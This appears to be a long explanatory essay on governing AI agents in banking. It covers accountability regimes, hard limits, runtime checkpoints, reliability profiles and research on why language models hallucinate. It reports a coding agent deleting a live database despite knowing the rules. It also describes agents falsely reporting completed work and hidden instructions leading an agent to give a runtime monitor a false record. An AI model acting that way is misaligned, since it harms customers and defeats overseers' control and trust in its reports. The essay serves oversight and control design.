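Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal approach, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Examiners' power to act on a bad answer is also disputed. In August the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule on unsafe practices and formal supervisory criticism, which the OCC (2026) presented as a way to concentrate on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such policies because they set a higher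 threshold for criticizing a bank. If she is right, examiners are asking more about AI while finding it harder to act on what they learn.

### Singapore's guidelines

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls should be in areas such as testing, human oversight, suppliers and monitoring. Institutions would have a year to adapt after the final version is issued.

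| Arrangement | Generative AI and agents | Who answers | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime, with SS1/23 for models | Covered by technology-neutral rules | A named senior manager, personally | Possible fine or ban if the bank broke a rule and the manager did not take reasonable steps |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Excluded | People the bank assigns to each task | No criticism for that alone |
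| US framework for OCC examiners | Main subject | Executives and owners whom the bank may name | No enforceable standard |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Covered | Board and senior management | No penalty in itself, but may count in the regulator's assessment of the institution |

Singapore's proposal is closer to the whole-process view than SR 26-2, because a bank could not avoid it by showing that a payment agent does not produce "quantitative estimates". Its scope also depends on how the bank actually uses AI, whereas the European AI Act's list of high-risk uses omits wholesale payments. Britain goes furthest in making an individual personally accountable, but its regime provides little detail on how to test or stop an agent.

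### Responsible for something nobody can stop

Critics of this approach point out that a bank can make an executive accountable for a process that nobody can inspect or stop. *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn* (Financial Reporter) quotes Dean Nash, a senior legal executive at Santander who also advises a compliance software company, as saying that the new systems "cannot be fully tested in advance". He called this a significant accountability problem. The problem grows as agents work for longer without supervision. Quartz (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours without human intervention.

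The executive who answers for the manufacturer's bank would be responsible for an agent whose supplier keeps the model's workings secret and updates it at short notice, a difficulty that consortium members raised in February. If he suspected a fault, he could switch the agent off, but the bank would by then have moved its payment clerks to other jobs, and 300 payments a day would stop. Some members worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system. An executive who signs a yearly declaration about such an agent is not much better placed than the reviewer with 96 seconds per payment.

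Supporters would answer that the executive had choices the reviewer never had. Before buying the agent, he could have required notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version until the bank had tested the new one. He could have kept enough trained clerks to handle urgent payments, and rehearsed a day without the agent. He can also test the agent without knowing the supplier's secrets. His staff can give it 500 invoices, including 50 forgeries of different kinds, and count how many of the forgeries it passes. SR 26-2 likewise expects banks to validate and monitor ordinary vendor models even when the code is proprietary. If the supplier refuses all these terms, the executive can refuse to buy, and the prospect of a personal fine gives him a reason to do so.

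This answers much of the objection, if the regulator treats buying an uncontrollable system as a failure in itself. The word "reasonable" is dangerous because, if every large bank buys from the same few suppliers on the same terms, an executive can argue that he did what any competent person in his position would have done. That argument may well succeed, leaving nobody accountable for the loss.

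Accountability within one firm also cannot deal with errors that many firms share. The consortium's workshop on contagion described mistakes that spread gradually and can be seen only by comparing firms, which no single bank's executive can do. British authorities can oversee a supplier directly once the finance ministry designates it as critical to the financial system, but the ministry had designated none by April 2026.

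Fining the executive also does not recover the £20 million. The threat of a fine may make him more careful about the next agent, but it does not stop this one from sending the payment. If he cannot watch every payment and cannot safely switch the agent off, he has to restrict beforehand what it can do.

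## The case for automatic action within enforced limits

Card issuers have restricted their automated systems in this way for years. When a customer taps a card, the fraud model approves or declines the purchase within milliseconds. If a bank received 10 million requests a day and had a person spend ten seconds on each, it would need almost 3,500 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break, and customers would have to wait at the till. Instead, the bank accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong and lets it only approve or decline purchases under rules the bank wrote in advance. The model cannot raise a customer's credit limit or send money to another bank.

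Supporters of automatic action within limits would extend this arrangement to other decisions that are too fast or too numerous for people to approve. They want safety to come from what a system cannot do. Finance already restricts people in similar ways, with position limits for traders and payment limits for clerks. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. An agent probably needs tighter ones, because it can repeat a mistake a thousand times before anyone notices.

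Card fraud is an easy case for this view, though, because the sums are small and card purchases are easier to reverse than wholesale payments. Containing losses from automatic action on wholesale payments depends more on the limits.

### How hard limits work

A hard limit is a restriction that software enforces and that neither the AI nor the ordinary user can override. An instruction to the AI is not a hard limit, however firm the wording. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber describes an incident at a company called PocketOS in which a coding agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. The agent could list the safety rules it was breaking, but its access still allowed it to delete the database.

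The first hard limit is therefore on credentials. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports a November warning to consumers from Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS. A customer's login typically lets an agent do whatever the customer can do, including adding a new payee. A bank can instead give its own agent a separate credential that expires at the end of the day and lets the agent read invoices and create payment orders only for suppliers already on file. The bank can also leave out a function, such as changing a supplier's account number, so that nobody can trick the agent into using it.

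Because small payments add up, the bank needs to cap the number of payments per hour and the total per day, as well as the size of each payment. The most it can lose in a day is then either the daily cap or the largest payment allowed × the number allowed per hour × the hours until someone notices a fault, whichever is smaller. With payments of up to £50,000, 40 payments an hour and three hours to notice, the bank could lose £6 million without a daily cap. A daily cap of £1 million would stop the agent after half an hour at that rate. The bank can work this out without knowing anything about the model, which is a large part of the appeal of hard limits.

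A cancellation window delays an action so that somebody can withdraw it. The bank might hold each order for 30 minutes before sending it to the wholesale system. The delay helps only if new information can arrive in that time, such as a supplier's reply to an automatic message about its changed account, and some payments are too urgent to wait.

A stop switch should cut the agent's access to the payment system, not ask the agent to stop. Rollback then restores the records the agent has changed. If the agent wrote a forged account number into a supplier's file, the bank can restore the previous day's version, but it cannot recover payments that have settled.

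The bank also has to choose a safe state for when the agent has stopped, in which the system does as little harm as possible until people can repair it. Declining every card would be a poor choice, because it would leave customers stranded at petrol stations. A card system might instead use a few fixed rules to approve small purchases and decline large ones. A payment agent might leave queued orders in place and pass the urgent ones to a clerk. The bank needs to rehearse stopping the agent and switching to the safe state before an emergency.

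### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Two trading failures that did not involve AI show what such limits can do. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and eventually lost more than $460 million. According to the order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm in October 2013, a technician had failed to install new code on one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. The function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

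Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but no software blocked orders to enforce it. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then attempted a rollback that nobody had rehearsed. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to make the same mistake.

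Citigroup's controls worked better ten years later, but still not well. The FCA described the case in its May 2024 final notice to Citigroup Global Markets. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered that figure in the field for the number of units and created a basket worth $444 billion. The system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them. A hard block stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA and the PRA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

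The block stopped 57% of the order while the warnings stopped none of it, which is good evidence for preferring blocks to warnings. But the amount that got past the block was still more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, because Citigroup had no hard block that would reject the whole basket. The trader also limited the damage by cancelling the order, which was possible because the algorithm happened to sell slowly. A bank that removed everyone who could notice such a mistake would have to be very sure that it had set its limits correctly.

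### The Agent Reliability Profile

An outsider who read Knight's policies would have found a $2 million limit and might have felt reassured. Hsu and colleagues proposed the Agent Reliability Profile in September 2026 to show whether the limits on an agent really exist. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI.

A profile is a signed document that describes one agent as a particular bank has set it up, including its model version, tools and credentials. It makes what Hsu and colleagues call a bounded claim, that the agent works reliably under stated conditions but not necessarily outside them. They write the conditions as S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is the agent's autonomy tier, and O is its setting, such as retail fraud alerts in one country. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls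 around it. Each part can be tested and found false. For example, the claim about actions is false if the agent's credential permits a prohibited action.

The tiers depend on what the agent does and what happens when it cannot continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but cannot act | Nobody, because a person is already doing the task |
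| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

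T2 means a human is in the loop, and card-fraud decisions are an example of T4. An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified is labeled U, for unprofiled. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system that hands over to an inattentive person. This is the central argument for automatic action within limits, but they support it with research on how people supervise automation rather than a comparison of T3 and T4 agents.

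Their example is an agent that handles money-laundering alerts. A customer of an American bank might deposit $9,500 in cash on four successive days, staying below the $10,000 mark above which the bank must report a cash transaction. Splitting deposits like this is called structuring, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. The agent reads the customer's history, compares it with the bank's guidance, drafts a summary of the case and recommends what to do. An analyst must approve any action, so the agent is at T2.

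Hsu and colleagues' scale of reversibility has twelve classes of action, and the alert agent may use only the first four: reading, analysing, drafting and recommending. It may not close the case, file a report with the authorities, contact the customer or freeze the account. The higher classes include moving funds, changing access rights and creating other agents. An agent that reads records all day without supervision is less risky on this scale than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. When several agents work together, the profile has to cover the whole group, because they can do what none could do alone if one retrieves the data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

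The draft lists 55 controls in six layers. In the model layer, the agent cites its evidence or declines to answer. In the tool layer, its credential lets it read customer data but not change it. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, requires the analyst's approval and logs each step. The computer environment keeps the agent away from other systems, and the other two layers cover groups of agents and shared platforms. Only some of these controls are hard limits. A read-only credential prevents changes whatever the model does, but a model that usually declines improper requests may still accept one. Hsu and colleagues include both kinds of control because different layers catch different failures.

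The alert agent must also meet some conditions, called floors, that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For example, it must not invent facts. If it wrote in a test that the customer had explained the cash as the proceeds of a car sale, when the records contain no such conversation, the bank could not issue the profile, even if the agent's recommendations were right 99% of the time. The agent should also recognize cases outside its scope. If the customer turns out to be moving money abroad through inflated trade invoices, a different form of laundering, the agent should stop and pass the case on.

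The profile has three levels of assurance. At level 1 the bank compiles it from its own documents and settings without running any tests. At level 2 the bank tests the agent, and at level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The bank records a level for the tier, the setting, the actions and the controls, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If nobody has tested whether the analyst really reviews anything, the overall level is therefore 1, even if an independent assessor has tested the credentials. Even a level 1 profile might have exposed Knight's unenforced limit, because the bank has to compare its written policies with the settings in use. A separate mark shows that an assessor has tested the agent in a shared environment, which allows comparisons between banks.

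The alert agent's profile lasts a month at most. It becomes void sooner if there is a material change, such as a new model version, a more consequential kind of action, a wider scope or the removal of an important control. If the logs show that the analyst approves everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even though the settings still require her approval. Banks can check for this by planting wrong recommendations and seeing whether she rejects them.

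Hsu and colleagues circulated the profile as a working draft for comment, and profiles for real agents have yet to be compiled. They concede that banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They also leave open which of the profile's measures best predict real incidents. Until that is known, a level 3 profile will be better evidence of how an agent performs in tests than of the losses it might cause.

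### Singapore's checkpoint

A profile describes an agent's limits, but other software has to enforce them. On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a framework for this, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), it addresses the risks of agents that act too fast for practical human oversight. Such agents may, for example, make payments, place trading orders and approve credit, according to Fintech News Singapore.

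SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The law firm Rajah & Tann describes the steps in its summary, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software checks the agent's identity against a register and retrieves the rules that apply, including the bank's policies, regulations and the customer's mandate. A disposition engine then chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A tamper-evident log records the decision.

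If a rule requires the account number to match an independent record, the engine can deny the £20 million payment on the forged invoice or escalate it to an employee. Without such a rule, the amount alone might still lead to escalation. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists reversibility, financial size, harm to the customer, regulatory sensitivity and novelty as the factors the engine weighs.

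Boksic also points to a weakness that the SAFR paper raises. An attacker who manipulates an agent with hidden instructions could get it to submit a false but consistent record of what it did, and the checkpoint would then base its decision on false information. Boksic proposes comparing the agent's record with an independent log of its actual calls to other software. Boksic's employer sells software that produces such logs, but the reasoning is sound.

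Like the profile, SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate either. Hsu and colleagues describe the two proposals as halves of one mechanism. SAFR determines whether a single action may proceed, while a profile shows outsiders what the agent may do and how well the bank has tested the agent's limits.

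Goh describes a further phase that MAS announced in November. Through a "know your agent" protocol, a bank will learn whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. MAS also plans a sandbox, or controlled trial, in which agents could manage companies' cash. The companies would set their agents' mandates, and the banks would decide the terms on which to accept each instruction.

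### An AI agent as cash manager

Limits keep an agent from doing the worst things, but a bank also wants good decisions within them. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether an AI agent could make such decisions as a bank's cash manager. A cash manager has to keep enough money in the wholesale payment system to make urgent payments, but idle money is expensive, and holding payments back delays other people. Aldasoro and Desai described three simplified situations to OpenAI's o3 model, which newer models have since overtaken, and asked what it would do. They ran each one ten times in separate sessions.

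In the first, the bank had $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same in all ten when the stated chance of the urgent payment was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai see this as a clear precautionary motive. But they had not told the model what a delay would cost, so there was no correct answer to compare with. Customers would probably complain if a cash manager held up their payments over a 0.1% chance of an urgent one.

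In the second, the bank again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. There was a 90% chance that $2 would come in during the same period and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine of ten runs. Aldasoro and Desai concede that this was not fully optimal. Sending $1 leaves $9 and sending $2 leaves $8, so either way the bank can make the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrives. The risk of falling short is 5% in both cases, but sending $2 settles twice as much, so the model consistently chose the worse option.

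In the third, the model had to choose how much money to set aside at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment was waiting, and there was a 90% chance that a $10 payment would follow. In each of the two periods, the bank had a 99% chance of receiving $5. The model set aside $5 in eight of ten runs, a sensible choice given the costs. But it estimated the probability of having to borrow later at 0.00045. The bank would fall short if the $10 payment arrived and either of the $5 receipts did not. If the receipts are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%, which is about 40 times the model's estimate. The error did no harm here, but it could if a bank used the estimate to decide how large a reserve to hold.

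Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online form with similar questions. Some of the questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form on its own and tended to ask for human help when it saw possible fraud or operational problems.

These results do not show that an agent can run a bank's cash desk. The model answered short questions about one bank, with the probabilities supplied, and no money moved. Aldasoro and Desai did not compare it with human cash managers or give it the rules of a real payment system. In their working paper, they concluded that the agent "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". In the abstract of the journal version, published in July 2026, they more cautiously call the recommendations "broadly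 consistent" with such practices and say that general-purpose models may assist with routine decisions. Limits would make the model's mistakes less important. If software kept a minimum balance in the bank's account, the bank would not have to rely on the model's estimate of the risk.

### Wrong decisions within the limits

Critics object that an action can stay within every limit and still be wrong. Suppose a bank lets its agent pay a manufacturer's invoices, up to £50,000 each, to verified accounts. A fraudster sends the manufacturer a forged invoice for £200 and gets his account verified, then sends another for £48,000 a month later. The agent pays it because the amount is below the cap and the account is verified.

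Monetary caps also don't prevent harms that involve no payment. If a card-fraud model wrongly declined one in 200 of its 10 million daily requests, it would block 50,000 genuine purchases a day without moving any money. Some of those customers would be abroad with no other way to pay.

Several agents can also cause trouble together even if each stays within its limits. The model in the cash experiment tended to hold payments back. If every bank used a similar agent, each might wait for money from the others, and payments across the system could stall. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge the risk of such synchronized behaviour, which their test of a single bank could not detect.

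Supporters can reply that limits are meant to keep the losses from wrong decisions affordable, not to prevent every wrong decision. People also approve wrong payments, as the reviewer with 96 seconds did, and without a cap her mistake cost £20 million instead of £48,000. A bank can limit patterns as well as amounts, for example by switching to the fallback rules if the rate of declined purchases suddenly doubles. The operator of a payment system can require banks to send a given share of their payments by noon. A bank can also check samples of decisions afterwards and send unusual or costly cases to a person.

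This argument is good where losses are small, measurable and easy to compensate, but weaker where the person who bears the loss did not choose the limit. A bank can easily absorb a loss of £48,000, but a small company might not survive until a refund arrives six months later. The bank should therefore base its caps on what its customers can afford to lose, which would lower many of the caps and send more payments to human reviewers.

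Even then, the cap gives only the worst case. Suppose the agent makes 300 payments a day averaging £3,000, which keeps it under its daily cap of £1 million. If it sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, it misdirects about £900 a day on average. If it sends one in 100, it misdirects about £9,000. Both error rates fall within the limits, so the bank still needs to know how often the agent is wrong.

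## Why language models give false answers and how operators reduce them

Banks would have much less reason to argue about who should check an agent's work if suppliers could bring that error rate down to zero, but people in the industry do not seem to expect this. *It's still not magic*, Patel's report for a London banking charity, describes a survey in which 78 senior practitioners and observers ranked misleading outputs and hallucinations second among the risks of AI, behind cyber threats and privacy breaches.

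Whether anyone can eliminate false answers depends partly on what counts as false. An agent can get a file wrong in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

### Errors in one loan memo

Suppose a furniture maker asks a bank for a loan. An agent reads the company's accounts, its bank statements, its entry in the company register and the bank's lending policy, and drafts a memo for a loan officer. The policy requires yearly cash flow of at least 1.25 times yearly debt payments. The accounts show cash flow of £180,000 this year and £240,000 last year. Debt payments, including the new loan, would be £120,000 a year, but a note on page 31 adds £40,000 for leased machinery, which the policy counts as debt. The correct ratio is 180 ÷ 160, or 1.125, so the application fails.

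| Error | What the agent writes | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The company's largest customer has renewed its contract until 2030 | No document mentions the contract |
| Omission | The ratio is 1.5 (180 ÷ 120) | The agent left out the leases on page 31 |
| Misreading | The ratio is 1.5 (240 ÷ 160) | The agent took last year's cash flow for this year's |
| Wrong tool use | The company has no unpaid court judgments | The agent searched for another company with a similar name |
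| False report of completed work | Both directors passed the sanctions check | One of the two checks timed out |

The omission and the misreading both give a ratio of 1.5, so an officer who sees only that number cannot tell whether there was an error or what it was.

The memo could also report every source accurately and still contain a wrong forecast from a credit model. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, built a prototype that combines a statistical credit model with a policy search and an agent. He trained the credit model on American consumer loans made up to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. It predicted default whenever the estimated risk was 23% or more, and about a third of its predictions were wrong. Banks have always made forecasting errors, and better factual accuracy in language models would not remove them.

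Researchers often use "hallucination" more broadly than the table does. Some count any answer that contradicts the text the model was given, which would include the misreading. Two suppliers can therefore quote different hallucination rates for the same set of memos.

### How errors arise in pretraining

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods, a stage called post-training.

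*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model should be expected to produce errors even if its training text contains none. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), proved a narrower result that did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a pile of statements about birthdays, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random false ones. Now use the model to sort the pile, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. If the model sorts badly, it will also write falsehoods, at roughly twice the rate of its sorting errors:

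error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the cutoff. If the model sorts 10% of the pile wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least about 19.5% of its birthday statements will be false.

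Both kinds of sorting error lead to false statements. If a false date scores above the cutoff, the model will sometimes write it. If a true date scores below the cutoff, the model still produces low-scoring text about as often as such text appeared in its training data, and most of it will be false because wrong dates far outnumber right ones.

The second part of this reasoning requires δ to be small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training produces such easy improvements.

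A base model rarely misspells a word but often invents a birthday, because spelling follows patterns it can learn from other words, whereas nobody can work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

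The number of facts that appear only once in training text indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

The furniture maker's lease payments may appear in one obscure filing, or nowhere. A model that had to state them from memory could only produce a plausible figure.

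Models have often invented books and articles, although real titles tend to appear in many places, so rarity is not the only cause of false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text and have trouble with questions unlike any in that text.

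### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it does not know a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

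One proposal is to give one point for a correct answer, deduct L points for a wrong one, give zero for abstaining, and state the penalty in the question. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × L. This is higher than the score for abstaining only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than | Expected score if 30% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
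|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer even when it is only 30% confident, but if the penalty is 9 points, it should abstain even when it is 80% confident.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is more accurate by two percentage points, but if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores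 −4. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than both.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the method raises the score from 43 to 52 per 100 questions.

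The models were also told the penalty for a wrong answer. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero unless they used the two-answer method. This suggests that a bank may not control guessing well enough by writing "mistakes are very costly" in its instructions.

The experiment shows that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two kinds of scoring and compare them. Still, their explanation is plausible, and their remedy is easy to try.

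### What the inevitability proof leaves open

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and they define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong no matter how much training it receives.

The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. One list contains all the models, including every stage of their training, and another contains all the questions. The correct answer to question 1 is chosen to be anything except model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 anything except model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

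The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on a loan memo. It shows that there is some set of correct answers the models would fail to match, but not that they must misstate the cash flow in a company's accounts. The same argument applies to any computer program that always gives an answer, including the software that calculates interest. Banks rely on that software because they use it only for a narrow range of questions.

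The proof also does not give an error rate. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but a bank might never ask one. The later paper *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their main theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database, and a bank would normally use a model this way. They also acknowledge that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

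Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because other models can abstain. They describe a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it could not read a company's accounts. A bank therefore has to decide how many unanswered questions it will accept to avoid one false answer.

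### What current scores measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misunderstand. The rate comes from a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including business and law. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

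Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, rather than how many of its answers are false. In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, so about 12% of its responses must have been wrong and about 9% were refusals or partial answers. Its hallucination rate was thus roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, although only about 13% of the answers it gave were false.

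The table sets these approximate results beside those of an imaginary model that is more cautious but knows less:

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 24 |
| Declined or partly answered | 90 | 576 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 57% | 4% |
| Share of full answers that are false | 13% | 6% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 67 | 38 |
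| Score with a penalty of 9 | −29 | 18 |

Fable is better if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one, but the cautious model is better if the penalty is nine times the credit. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more if the test instructions had included the higher penalty.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had hallucination rates of 4% at certain settings. But a low rate does not make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

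Rates can fall quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for the predecessor of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 51% for Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model guessing less, which fits the view that developers can train models to abstain.

GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, measures how well a model reads documents it is given, which a test of memory does not. That makes it closer to the work on the loan memo, though it covers ten professional fields rather than finance alone. Models answer questions about 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, and have to combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. According to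 Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all ten only 35% of the time, so this result does not mean that two-thirds of what GPT-6 Astra wrote was false. The strict grading still suits a loan memo, because a memo that got nine things right but missed the leases would lead to the wrong decision.

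Tests of agents measure whether they complete a job. In AutomationBench, which simulates business software, an agent earns credit for the share of its objectives that it completes without breaking a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 69%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 67%. EnterpriseOps-Gym has agents carry out multi-step office work and grades them on the final state of the databases, so an agent that claimed to have updated a record but hadn't would fail. τ³-Banking has agents search a large collection of documents and use tools to solve bank customers' problems.

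### Source documents and arithmetic

The most common remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Without retrieval, the loan officer's agent might give the bank's minimum ratio as 1.2, which is plausible but wrong. If the software supplies the bank's policy, the agent can copy the correct figure, 1.25.

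However, the search can return the wrong passage. Tiwari tested three search methods with 28 questions about a lending policy. The best method put the right section first for 26 of them, and all three included it in the top five every time. The top-five result is weaker evidence because the questions covered only nine sections. A large bank's policy may run to hundreds of pages, with old versions still on file, and the agent might retrieve last year's minimum.

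Retrieval can also miss a passage that uses different words. A search for "debt payments" might not find a note headed "right-of-use assets", which is how accountants often describe leased machinery. The agent would then omit the leases even though it correctly read everything it received. If a search for the customer's contract finds nothing, a model that learned to guess on tests may still invent a renewal. Kalai and colleagues argue that search in general supplies missing facts but does not change the reward for guessing when it fails.

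Arithmetic errors are easier to fix. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models process text in chunks that may contain several letters, which makes it hard to count them. A newer model that spelled the word out step by step got it right. A bank does not have to rely on better models, because the agent can pass the numbers to a calculator or have a database do the sums.

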